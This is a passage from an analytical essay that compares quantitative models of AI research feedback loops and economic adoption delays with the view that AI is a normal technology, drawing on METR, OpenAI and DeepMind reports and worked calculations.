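Neither run matches both targets, since the one with the right growth automates work too slowly and the other grows too fast at roughly the right pace of automation. An automation rate between the two might come closer on both counts, but the model would still have no delay between AI being able to do a task and being used for it. At 1.7% a year, machines take about 13 years from 2023, until around 2036, to take over the first 20% of today's human tasks. The target is for AI to be *able* to do 20% of cognitive tasks by 2032 at the latest. The lists of tasks differ,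 but this run, too, gets its slow growth largely by assuming weak AI.

A user could instead let AI advance quickly and rely on a very negative ρ. Suppose AI does 90% of all tasks by 2036, ρ is −5 and workers can't move between occupations. Combined labour then grows by at most 4.7% a year over the decade, and output grows by less if the stock of buildings and machines lags behind. In this economy, AI does nearly all the tasks and most people are stuck in occupations where they are no longer needed. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect people to still be doing most of their present work in 2036, because their employers will have barely begun to reorganise. Output growth might be similar in both cases, but a survey of who does which tasks would distinguish them.

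Even if growth is slow, AI's other effects may not be. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of the dangers forward, since damage to a single link can stop the whole chain. For example, someone with access to an AI that has superhuman programming skills could use it to break into the financial system before the rest of the economy is automated.

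## Slowing the automation of AI research

AI research could speed up even if most of the economy adopts AI slowly. A few companies do most of the research on the largest models, and they can use their own AI for it without waiting for hospitals or insurers to reorganise. AI capability could then jump within a year or two while world economic growth stayed near 3%. That outcome is compatible with the slow-diffusion forecast but fits less well with the wider normal-technology view, since Narayanan and Kapoor concede that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. A model that fully represents their view therefore also needs values for the inputs that govern how AI speeds up AI research.

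### The equation for software progress

Most models of the loop use some version of an equation from the economics of innovation. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *E* the research effort that goes into improving it:

- growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps when many researchers work at once. In Davidson's 2023 model, doubling the effort counts as about 1.6 times as much, so λ is about 0.7. The exponent β sets how much harder further gains become as software improves, and *k* is a constant. The ratio λ / β, usually called *r*, is the return to software research, or roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

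While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire, and *A* settles into growing at *r* times that rate. Once AI does all of it, *E* depends on *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting *A* in place of *E* gives:

- growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, each improvement speeds up research more than using up the easy ideas slows it down. Progress then accelerates without any new hardware, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down.

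| Worked calculation: first doubling takes two months, number of chips fixed | λ | β | *r* | Time for a thousandfold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | About 12 months |
| At the threshold | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 20 months |
| Below the threshold | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | About 5 years |

Even in the last row, efficiency rises eightfold in the first seven and a half months. Setting *r* below 1 rules out an explosion, but the loop is still fast if research has already sped up a lot by the time AI takes it over.

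The equation also leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. A common way to include it is to let *E* equal labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. Karthik Tadepalli takes these weights from a model by Ryan Greenblatt, the reviewer of GATE. Better software multiplies the AI labour, but the number of chips for experiments stays the same. Progress then accelerates only if 0.55 × *r* is above 1, which means *r* must be above about 1.8. With the first row's *r* of 1.4, progress slows, and the thousandfold gain takes about two and a half years instead of one (a worked calculation).

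How much this supports the slow forecast depends on the kind of experiments the research needs. If better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, the same chips can run more experiments and the threshold moves back towards 1. The threshold stays high if useful experiments require models near the largest size, because companies tend to use any compute they save to make those models bigger.

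Nobody has measured *r* well. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) used past efficiency gains to argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson's 2023 setting, an *r* of 1.25, is above the simple threshold but below the threshold with fixed experiment compute. So the same estimate of *r* can imply that the feedback overcomes diminishing returns or that it doesn't, depending on how much experiments matter.

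### Two models of the loop

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start their model at the moment when AI can do all AI research. The model, from the research group Forethought, has three main inputs:

- how much faster software progress becomes at that moment, from 2 to 32 times
- *r*, from 0.4 to 3.6
- how far software can still improve before it reaches its limits, from 6 to 16 factors of ten

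*r* falls as software approaches the limit, so any explosion eventually ends. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that the loop produces more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it produces more than ten years of progress in that time.

These ranges already include a slow loop. With a twofold initial speed-up, an *r* of 0.4 and λ at 0.7 in the simple equation, each doubling of efficiency cuts the pace to slightly under half, so the speed-up is gone after about one doubling. This is a worked calculation, not a run of the paper's model. A commenter on the paper worried that readers would mistake its formal presentation for evidence that the estimates constrain the forecast. That seems fair, since the highest *r* in the range is nine times the lowest and the threshold lies between them.

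The model begins after AI has mastered the last research tasks, so a user who thinks those tasks will be very hard to automate can't enter that assumption. The AI Futures Project's model begins earlier. In it, AI first takes over coding and then gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Better taste produces more progress from the same number of experiments, which partly makes up for scarce chips.

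The coding milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The effective compute needed to reach this milestone is one of the model's most important inputs, and the team has repeatedly revised its estimate. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

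The original method extrapolated the length of coding tasks AI could complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) came to prefer coding uplift, which is how many times as fast a company's engineers work with AI. They estimate how long the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 takes to double. In a hypothetical company where uplift is now 1.5 and this excess doubles every six months, the excess would grow from 0.5 to 4 in 18 months, so engineers would work five times as fast. A user of the model who holds the normal-technology view would choose a longer doubling time or require a much higher uplift before counting coding as automated.

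The November update came after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%, so they discarded the simulated paths that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up.

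| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Simulated paths that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent progress in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of labour uplift keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose over its entire human research staff. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the model's dates moved later because the remaining paths showed slower growth.

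The February date deserves less trust than the other two. The model gave the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance, so either the inputs were unusual or the equations are wrong, and keeping only the paths that match the speed-up assumes the inputs were unusual. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and came to no strong conclusion. But the simpler extrapolations, which don't need that assumption, also give dates within two years. A sceptic of those dates has to dispute the 1.7 figure or argue that the recent trend won't last.

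### Why the loop stays weak in GATE

In GATE, AI helps research only by making the world richer, and this effect is small because the exponent on research spending is only 0.14. Making software progress ten times as fast takes about 14 million times the spending (calculated from the exponent), which is more than an economy of roughly today's size could fund. This is why Potlogea and Ho link a software explosion in GATE to absurdly fast economic growth.

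A sceptic therefore doesn't need to change anything in GATE to get a slow loop. But a GATE run isn't evidence that the loop will be slow, because the equations hardly allow a fast one. The user can still lower the software ceiling, although the default is already modest. It allows a 10,000-fold improvement from 2025, while the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range allows a millionfold improvement from full automation onwards. GATE has no input for experiments. In the review that Epoch AI published, Greenblatt pointed out that the model doesn't specify how much computing they use, although he thought research used more than either training or useful work.

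### Normal-technology reasons for a slow loop

Narayanan and Kapoor briefly discuss the speed of AI research in their original essay. The number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, but they doubt that progress has kept up, because researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and transformers, the design behind today's language models, have dominated for most of the past ten years despite well-known weaknesses. New methods may also need more computing than anyone can afford. They say recursive self-improvement is possible, but AI development already relies heavily on AI, so they expect the role of automation to grow gradually.

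| Reason for a slow loop | Input | How a user would enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Returns to research | Lower *r* in Davidson and Houlden's model |
| New methods need costly computing | Need for experiments | Give experiment compute more weight in the AI Futures Project's model |
| The field may be stuck with one design | Limits on efficiency | Bring the limit closer in Davidson and Houlden's model, or lower GATE's software ceiling |
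| Automation of research grows gradually | Difficulty of the last research tasks | Raise the effective compute for an Automated Coder and slow the growth of research taste |

The crowding argument could apply even more strongly to AI researchers. A thousand copies of one model may well tend to pursue the same ideas, which would make λ very low. But a company can instruct some copies to pursue unfashionable ideas, which is difficult to do with professors.

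Together, these inputs can make the loop very slow. With an *r* of 0.7 and experiment compute held fixed and given a weight of 0.45, the thousandfold gain takes about 22 years if the first doubling takes two months, and about 66 years if it takes six (worked calculations). New chips would shorten both times. The existing equations can therefore represent a slow loop, and the disagreement here is mostly about the values of the inputs.

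### Reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents now do three days of work for each day its human researchers do.

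If a day of an agent's work were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have four times the research labour its staff supply alone. A calculation with the weights above then gives about 2.1 times as much research effort and, with λ at 0.7, software progress about 1.7 times as fast. This estimate is probably too high, because people still set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its activity figures, since research has many possible bottlenecks. Its numbers support an initial speed-up factor between 1 and 2.

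The company's later post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates that agents given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that success varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at checking training runs but failing 75% of the time at writing code for running finished models.

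This spread is a reason to set the difficulty of the last research tasks high, but not too high, because the success rate doubled in seven months. If the odds of success improved by the same factor over the next seven months, agents would complete about 71% of such tasks by May 2027. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate can fall if they start delegating harder ones, and it is weak evidence about tasks they never delegate.

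AI agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. This is some evidence that computing should have a substantial weight in the research equation.

Google DeepMind provided the best evidence for a slow loop, at least until late November. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and investment in the organisation. These findings support an initial speed-up close to 1 and show that AI can write most of the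 code without removing the bottleneck.

In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. He may have meant only that AI helps build its successors, which could be true even if people still do the hardest parts. The October report is better evidence about the size of the effect because it is based on measurements, but Google DeepMind has released stronger models since, so the report doesn't justify entering "no speed-up" for 2027 in a takeoff model.

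### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The strongest public case for a fast loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the 80% figure. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, training compute and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

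The result surprised people who had expected AI research to speed up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a twofold speed-up would require. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. The steps are:

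1. AI progress comes from training compute as well as software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Software progress depends on labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
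3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12 times. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

Cotra's calculation is a problem for sceptics who give experiments a large weight. If labour's weight were 0.3 instead of 0.5, a 2.5-fold increase in software progress would require about 21 times as much labour (a worked calculation). Unless experiment compute has also grown, a sceptic who accepts METR's estimate must therefore believe that AI has raised researchers' productivity even more than Cotra thinks it has.

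*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. If Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion to its researchers' productivity, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. That would support the higher threshold for *r* and make the feedback loop depend on the supply of chips, which nobody can increase tenfold in a few months.

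The speed-up could also have come from training models to reason at length, without help from automated researchers. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running notes, the blogger nostalgebraist compares companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length and AI agents were still too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, the speed-up is a single step up to a faster but steady pace, and the right value for AI's own contribution is close to 1.

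METR partly anticipates this objection, since it attributes only the *current* acceleration mainly to AI and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Whether that is enough depends on the redacted evidence. Given what is public, a sceptic could defend an AI speed-up factor of 1.2 to 1.4, while anyone who trusts METR's reading of the redacted evidence could reasonably use 1.7.

### Pretraining loss and the limits of software

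Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same unpublished sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

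The research loop could have produced this drop, but the timing also fits a combination of human ideas and unused computing capacity. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A few models released over less than a year aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so the figures don't justify a particular value of *r*.

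Lower loss may also add less to research ability than the sevenfold figure suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two indexes of finished models' capabilities show no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

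The loss data bear most directly on the limits of efficiency. If the current design were near its limit, loss should be levelling off, but at OpenAI it is falling faster than before. Some of that fall comes from extra computing, so it doesn't show that software can improve by another six orders of magnitude, let alone sixteen. But a user who wants a slow loop can now better justify weighting experiments heavily, or making the last tasks difficult, than setting a software ceiling just above today's models.

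## Adding a delay between capability and use

Changing the existing inputs to Davidson's model or GATE can slow AI research, but adding an adoption delay requires one more equation. The toy model used a fixed five-year delay, so a sudden jump in capability produced an equally sudden jump in use five years later. A better equation would let use catch up gradually.

### An equation for the deployed share

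Let *f* be the automatable share and *d* the deployed share:

- yearly change in *d* = (*f* − *d*) / τ

The deployed share rises whenever it is below the automatable share, *f*, and it rises faster when the gap is wider. The pace depends on the input τ (tau), the average adoption delay in years. If *f* stayed constant, about 28% of the gap would close in a year with a τ of 3, and about 10% with a τ of 10. In effect, every task that AI can do but people don't yet use it for has the same chance of adoption each year.

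Suppose AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in three years, roughly Davidson's median takeoff, and that nobody uses it at the start. If τ is 3 years, people use AI for 42% of tasks by the time it can do them all, and the share of tasks they use it for takes about nine years to rise from 20% to 95%. If τ is 10 years and capability grows the same way, people use AI for only 16% of tasks after three years, and the rise from 20% to 95% takes about 28 years.

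In Davidson's model, a modeller would replace *f* with *d* in the production function for goods and services, and decide separately how to treat research. The modeller would also need to define the automatable share without Davidson's one-year condition, because otherwise a model with a long delay would count some of the reorganising twice. In GATE, the delay would also affect investment, because the planner would foresee it and probably buy fewer chips at first.

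### An S-shaped alternative

This equation has an awkward shape for the slow-diffusion forecast. Adoption is fastest at the moment AI becomes able to do everything, and it slows down from then on. Factory electrification began slowly and sped up later. An S-shaped curve has that pattern:

- yearly change in *d* = *r* × *d* × (1 − *d* / *f*)

Here *r* is the rate at which use grows while it is still rare. Use grows in proportion to existing use, as it would if firms copied one another, and levels off as it approaches what AI can do. The starting share has to be above zero, because with no firms to copy, use would never grow.

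Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, points out that the same curve has a second explanation. If the cost of automation falls steadily and most tasks are of average difficulty, automation first reaches a few easy tasks, then many average ones, and finally the few hard ones. So the shape alone doesn't show whether people are copying each other or waiting for lower prices. This matters for forecasting because cheaper AI would speed up adoption much more directly if people are waiting for lower prices.

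The S-curve below starts at a deployed share of 1%, with *r* at 13% a year. The growth figures use the toy model and add 3% a year of ordinary growth.

| Worked calculation; AI can do every task after 3 years | τ = 3 | τ = 10 | τ = 20 | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed share after 3 years | 42% | 16% | 8% | 1.5% |
| After 10 years | 94% | 58% | 36% | 4% |
| After 20 years | Over 99% | 85% | 61% | 12% |
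| Time from 20% to 80% | 4.5 years | 14 years | 28 years | 21 years |
| Time from 20% to 95% | 9 years | 28 years | 55 years | 33 years |
| Average growth over the first 20 years | 40% a year | 13% a year | 8% a year | 3.6% a year |

With τ at 20, the average delay and the time from 20% to 80% both match the slow-diffusion targets, but growth is above the 5% ceiling. The toy model overstates growth because it treats cognitive tasks as the whole economy. If they were half of all work, growth would be about 4.9%, just under the ceiling. The S-curve fits better, giving a typical task a delay of about 34 years and meeting every other target too. This match isn't evidence for the forecast, because *r* was chosen to produce it, but it shows that one extra equation can express what none of the existing inputs could.

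A weakness of the S-curve is that its forecast depends heavily on the starting share, which hardly matters in the simpler equation. The plausible range for 2026 was 0.5% to 5%. Use takes about 30 years to reach 20% of tasks at the lower end of that range, and about 12 years at the upper end. Better measurement of how much work people hand over to AI today would therefore narrow the forecast considerably.

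### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson already distinguishes in words between capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve, and impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI's effect on a particular domain grows. The three-year median is for capabilities takeoff. Davidson's guess that deployment would take ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95% is for impact takeoff, and it assumes that AI does what its developers intend.

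Davidson gives several reasons for the longer figure, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept nearly all of them. New technologies usually take time to spread, and the workers and organisations that AI would replace will try to block it. People will also hesitate to let AI make important decisions, even with strong evidence that it is safe, partly because the idea feels creepy.

In the simple equation, ten years corresponds to a τ of about 3.5. A τ of 10 gives 28 years, a fair reading of "decades, not years", so Davidson and the normal-technology camp differ by a factor of about three in τ. The stricter target of 20 to 30 years for the rise from 20% to 80% needs a τ of 14 to 22, which makes the factor four to six. Both sides expect use to trail capability, and surveys of adoption could in principle measure the lag.

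They disagree more deeply about whether τ stays constant as AI improves. Davidson has little confidence in the ten-year estimate and describes two ways the delay could collapse. AI companies might reserve their best systems for their own research until that research yields little more, then suddenly start selling systems far more capable than those already on the market. Superhuman AI might also overcome barriers to its use, for example by honestly persuading regulators to allow wider use so that it can cure diseases.

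Letting τ fall as capability rises greatly shortens the transition. In a worked calculation where τ is 10 until year four and then drops to 1, the rise from 20% to 95% takes about three years instead of 28. Davidson's best guess is that AI goes from matching people at all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them in less than a year. A modeller who enters a cautious τ but lets it fall with capability can end up with a faster transition than that.

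Narayanan and Kapoor reject this because they think many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as expecting this to hold even for recursive self-improvement. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) relays a similar argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities, that people wrongly infer rapid deployment from AI's potential to improve itself. The warning about this inference is reasonable, but it doesn't supply a value for τ.

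A better argument for a stable delay is that organisations learn to trust a system in stages. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. More capable AI may pass each stage at the first attempt, but that doesn't shorten a stage with a fixed length, such as a trial that follows patients for a year.

But effort and money can shorten other parts of the delay. OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use AI, and the engineers have also worked directly with farmers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a sign that AI companies now accept how hard adoption is. It also suggests that τ depends partly on how much companies will pay to reduce it.

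Latham-Proença usefully separates delays caused by weak incentives from delays caused by missing skills or electricity. Historical delays come from technologies with ordinary payoffs. Much larger payoffs should bring adoption forward in the first case but may do little in the second. A single τ for the whole economy can't represent this difference, so a careful model would have at least two, one that falls as AI becomes more valuable and one that doesn't.

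### Does AI research have to wait?

Davidson largely exempts AI research from the delay because AI companies face little regulation of how they do research, their staff know which tasks to automate, and each improvement helps them build the next system. By the time AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy, Davidson's cautious guess is that it will have automated 20% of those in AI research and sped up progress 1.3-fold. A more aggressive guess is 40% and 1.8-fold.

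Extending the example shows how much the exemption matters. Suppose human researchers alone would take 12 years to bring AI from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, as in the faster of Davidson's full-model runs without AI automation. Suppose also that progress speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − *x*) when AI does a share *x* of the research. This factor is 1.25 at 20% and 1.7 at 40%, close to Davidson's guesses.

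| Use of AI inside AI companies | Time for AI to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks (worked calculation) |
|---|---|
| No delay | 5 years |
| τ = 3 | 8 years |
| τ = 10 | 10 years |
| AI companies never use AI for research | 12 years |

The first row matches Davidson's five-year result. A ten-year delay inside AI companies doubles that time, which is still far short of several decades.

If AI companies are exempt from the delay and everyone else follows the S-curve, people are using AI for about 2% of tasks when it becomes able to do all of them, and economic growth has barely changed. Davidson gives a probability of about 15% to a similar outcome, in which AI is adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, not counting its work on AI research, when it first becomes powerful enough to disempower humanity. That sum corresponds to about 6% of cognitive tasks, which the S-curve reaches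 only after 14 years. Combining the slow-diffusion forecast with an exemption for AI companies therefore makes an outcome that Davidson thinks fairly unlikely the expected one.

Narayanan makes the opposite case in his World Bank slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. He argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so adoption "puts a speed limit on innovation". His example is again self-driving cars. *Lab vs. Life* describes this as a basic difference from *AI 2027*, where superintelligence develops in relative isolation inside a research lab. In the normal-technology account, progress depends on repeated exchanges between research and real-world use.

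If Narayanan is right, the automatable and deployed shares depend on each other, and a three-year rise in *f* can't happen while *d* stays near zero. This dependence would slow the whole loop and weaken the claim that impacts will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, because slow use would hold back capabilities too. But innovation is the product stage in Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages, so the speed limit may apply mainly to products, a narrower reading that avoids the conflict.

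Some tasks probably need much more real-world practice than others. An AI company can check whether code runs or a proof is valid without any customers, but it can't find out in a lab how well an AI handles a frightened patient or a difficult supplier. This supports exempting much of AI research from the delay and letting adoption limit the automatable share in work that needs real-world practice. The research speed-ups that METR and OpenAI report also suggest that the delay inside AI companies is already short, at least for coding.

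The τ for AI research may not be zero, however. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research projects can't make full use of many AI agents until they have ways to divide work among them. Anthropic's agent teams are an early example of such a method. In the past, these methods improved fast enough that projects were more often short of researchers or equipment than of ways to divide the work. If automation suddenly supplied vast amounts of research labour, organising it could become the harder problem. A τ of a few months to a year would allow for this.

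The exemption also depends on investors paying for chips before AI is widely used. If Davidson's investment surge began only when people were using AI for 6% of tasks, the S-curve would delay it by about 14 years, and AI companies would have much less computing power in the meantime. So far investors haven't waited. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) notes that they are betting trillions on AI and will need even more in revenue to be proved right. Investors can fund the research loop for some years before use catches up, but they might not keep doing so through a delay of several decades.

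Attackers, like AI companies, may be an exception. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can cause harm with AI without going through slow organisational adoption. A long τ in the rest of the economy is therefore weak evidence about how soon misuse could become serious.

### Lags that come out of a model

The value of τ so far is an assumption. Latham-Proença's note, which explains the calculations behind Coefficient Giving's post, derives a delay from costs instead. The delay is between rich and poor countries, and it arises as follows:

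1. Each task has a cost when a worker does it and a cost when a machine does it.
2. Machine costs fall by the same percentage every year, and firms switch as soon as the machine is cheaper.
3. In a poorer country, workers cost less for the same output, while machines cost more to finance and run.
4. The switch therefore happens later, once machine costs have fallen far enough to make up the difference.

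The length of the delay is:

- *D* = *h* × log₂(*R*)

Here *h* is the number of years machine costs take to halve, and *R* is the ratio of machine costs to worker costs in the poorer country divided by the same ratio in the richer one. If costs halve every three years and *R* is 10, the delay is about ten years. Coefficient Giving imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, where the worker costs $2,000. The robot's cost would have to fall 25-fold to match the Lilongwe worker's, which would take about 14 years at the same halving time.

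The formula can also describe a delay within one country, if *R* is how many times more AI costs than a worker when it first becomes able to do a task. If costs halve every three years, AI would have to start out about 100 times as expensive as a worker to produce a 20-year delay, and about 10,000 times as expensive to produce a 40-year delay. If costs halve every year, even a 20-year delay would require a ratio of about a million (worked calculations). Falling costs could easily explain a delay of a few years, but they are unlikely to explain one of decades. The slow-diffusion forecast therefore depends on barriers that don't shrink as AI gets cheaper, such as the time it takes to reorganise a firm or change a law. Latham-Proença's formula leaves out these fixed costs of adoption.

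The note also implies that a single falling machine cost can't produce both a rapid rise in capability and a decades-long delay in use. Its central scenario has a 15-year automation transition in rich countries and a ten-year lag for poorer ones. If machine costs fell five times as fast, the transition would shrink to three years and the lag to two.

Latham-Proença assumes the 15 years, allowing a few years for AI research and software-heavy industries and roughly another decade for construction, power, logistics, regulation and organisational change, but is not firmly committed to the total. The note has no separate estimate of how long rich countries leave capable AI unused, because it combines progress in AI with its deployment. The total is still closer to Davidson's ten years than to a diffusion of several decades.

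Any delay also implies that use eventually catches up with capability. Historical data in the note suggest that it may not, since countries outside the West have used new technologies only 47% as intensively as Western ones, on average, even after the technologies arrived. A permanent shortfall lowers the maximum level of automation, which no value of *D* or τ can reproduce. In the note's formula, growth in rich countries ends up at 18% a year if machines take over all the remaining human tasks, 12.1% if they take over three-quarters and 7.7% if they take over half.

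Another model from 2026 derives a lag from the physical work of rebuilding an economy. It divides the American economy into 71 sectors and assumes that robots and AI can replace every worker from the start. A planner keeps consumption at today's level and uses everything else for growth. Growth is slow at first because the economy makes a lot of consumer goods and services but too little of the machinery and metal needed for new factories. Output of metal and machinery doubles within months. Energy takes longest to expand because power plants need so much equipment.

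| Published runs of the 71-sector model | Energy output doubles | Doubles again |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment runs as much as it does today | After 4.3 years | 1.9 years later |
| Equipment runs day and night | After 2.4 years | 1.4 years later |
| Day and night, half of output saved, new capital takes half a year to build | After 4.3 years | 2.3 years later |

Even if people save only 30% of output and new capital takes a year to build, the first doubling takes less than seven years. Scrapping or converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, because people still need most of them and houses are of little use for making steel.

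This lag begins only after AI and robots can do all work and everyone is willing to let them. For physical production, it would partly add to τ, but a law firm automating its paperwork could avoid most of it. The planner also needs no permits, faces no objections from neighbours or unions, and redirects capital from the first day, which real investors might not do. The result, a matter of years, is therefore a rough minimum for how long the physical economy would take to respond. To stretch the response to decades, a modeller would have to add permits, objections and hesitant investors, and estimate the delay from each.

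## Normal-technology claims that the models leave out

Adding an adoption delay takes one extra equation, but it represents only the claim about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor also make claims about what people will work on, how AI systems learn and who controls them, and neither Davidson's model nor GATE has an input for these. Some of these claims would need a new equation, while others give reason to doubt that a variable such as the automatable share measures the right thing.

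### New work, including the supervision of AI

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of people's new work to be AI control, such as monitoring and auditing AI systems or telling them precisely what to do. Factory work has already changed in this way. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution involved manual labour, while factory workers today spend much of their time running machines, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns.

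Both models let displaced workers move only to other tasks on the original list. Epoch AI calls this fixed list a limitation of GATE and says it left out new tasks partly because they would make the model much harder to compute.

The growth model in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) already includes the missing equation. Its list of tasks starts at size 1 and expands as research creates new ones. Setting one input, χ, to zero makes the list fixed. AI speeds up research in this model, so automation also makes new tasks arrive faster. The examples of new tasks include prompt engineering and synthetic data generation, which aren't very reassuring because AI models can do a good deal of both.

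How much work is left for people depends on how quickly AI learns the new tasks. Suppose the list of tasks grows by *n* per cent a year, people do every new task at first, and AI takes over *a* per cent of people's tasks each year. The share of tasks that people do then settles at *n* / (*n* + *a*).

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over each year | People's long-run share if the list grows 1% a year | If it grows 5% a year |
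|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 37% | 75% |
| 4% | 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 2% | 9% |

The first two rates in these worked calculations are the starting rates in Jones and Tonetti's two calibrations, and the third is closer to the rate in a takeoff lasting a few years. At that speed, new tasks preserve much human work only if they arrive extremely quickly or if AI can't learn them.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* doubts that enough such tasks will remain once AI can replace human thought and robots can replace physical labour. The economist Alex Imas argues that people will spend more on goods and services whose value depends on a human providing them. The paper tentatively disagrees, because the market for television and film is at least 20 times the size of the market for theatre. If Imas is right, a modeller can represent these tasks as a share permanently done by humans, as Jones and Tonetti do in one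 of their cases.

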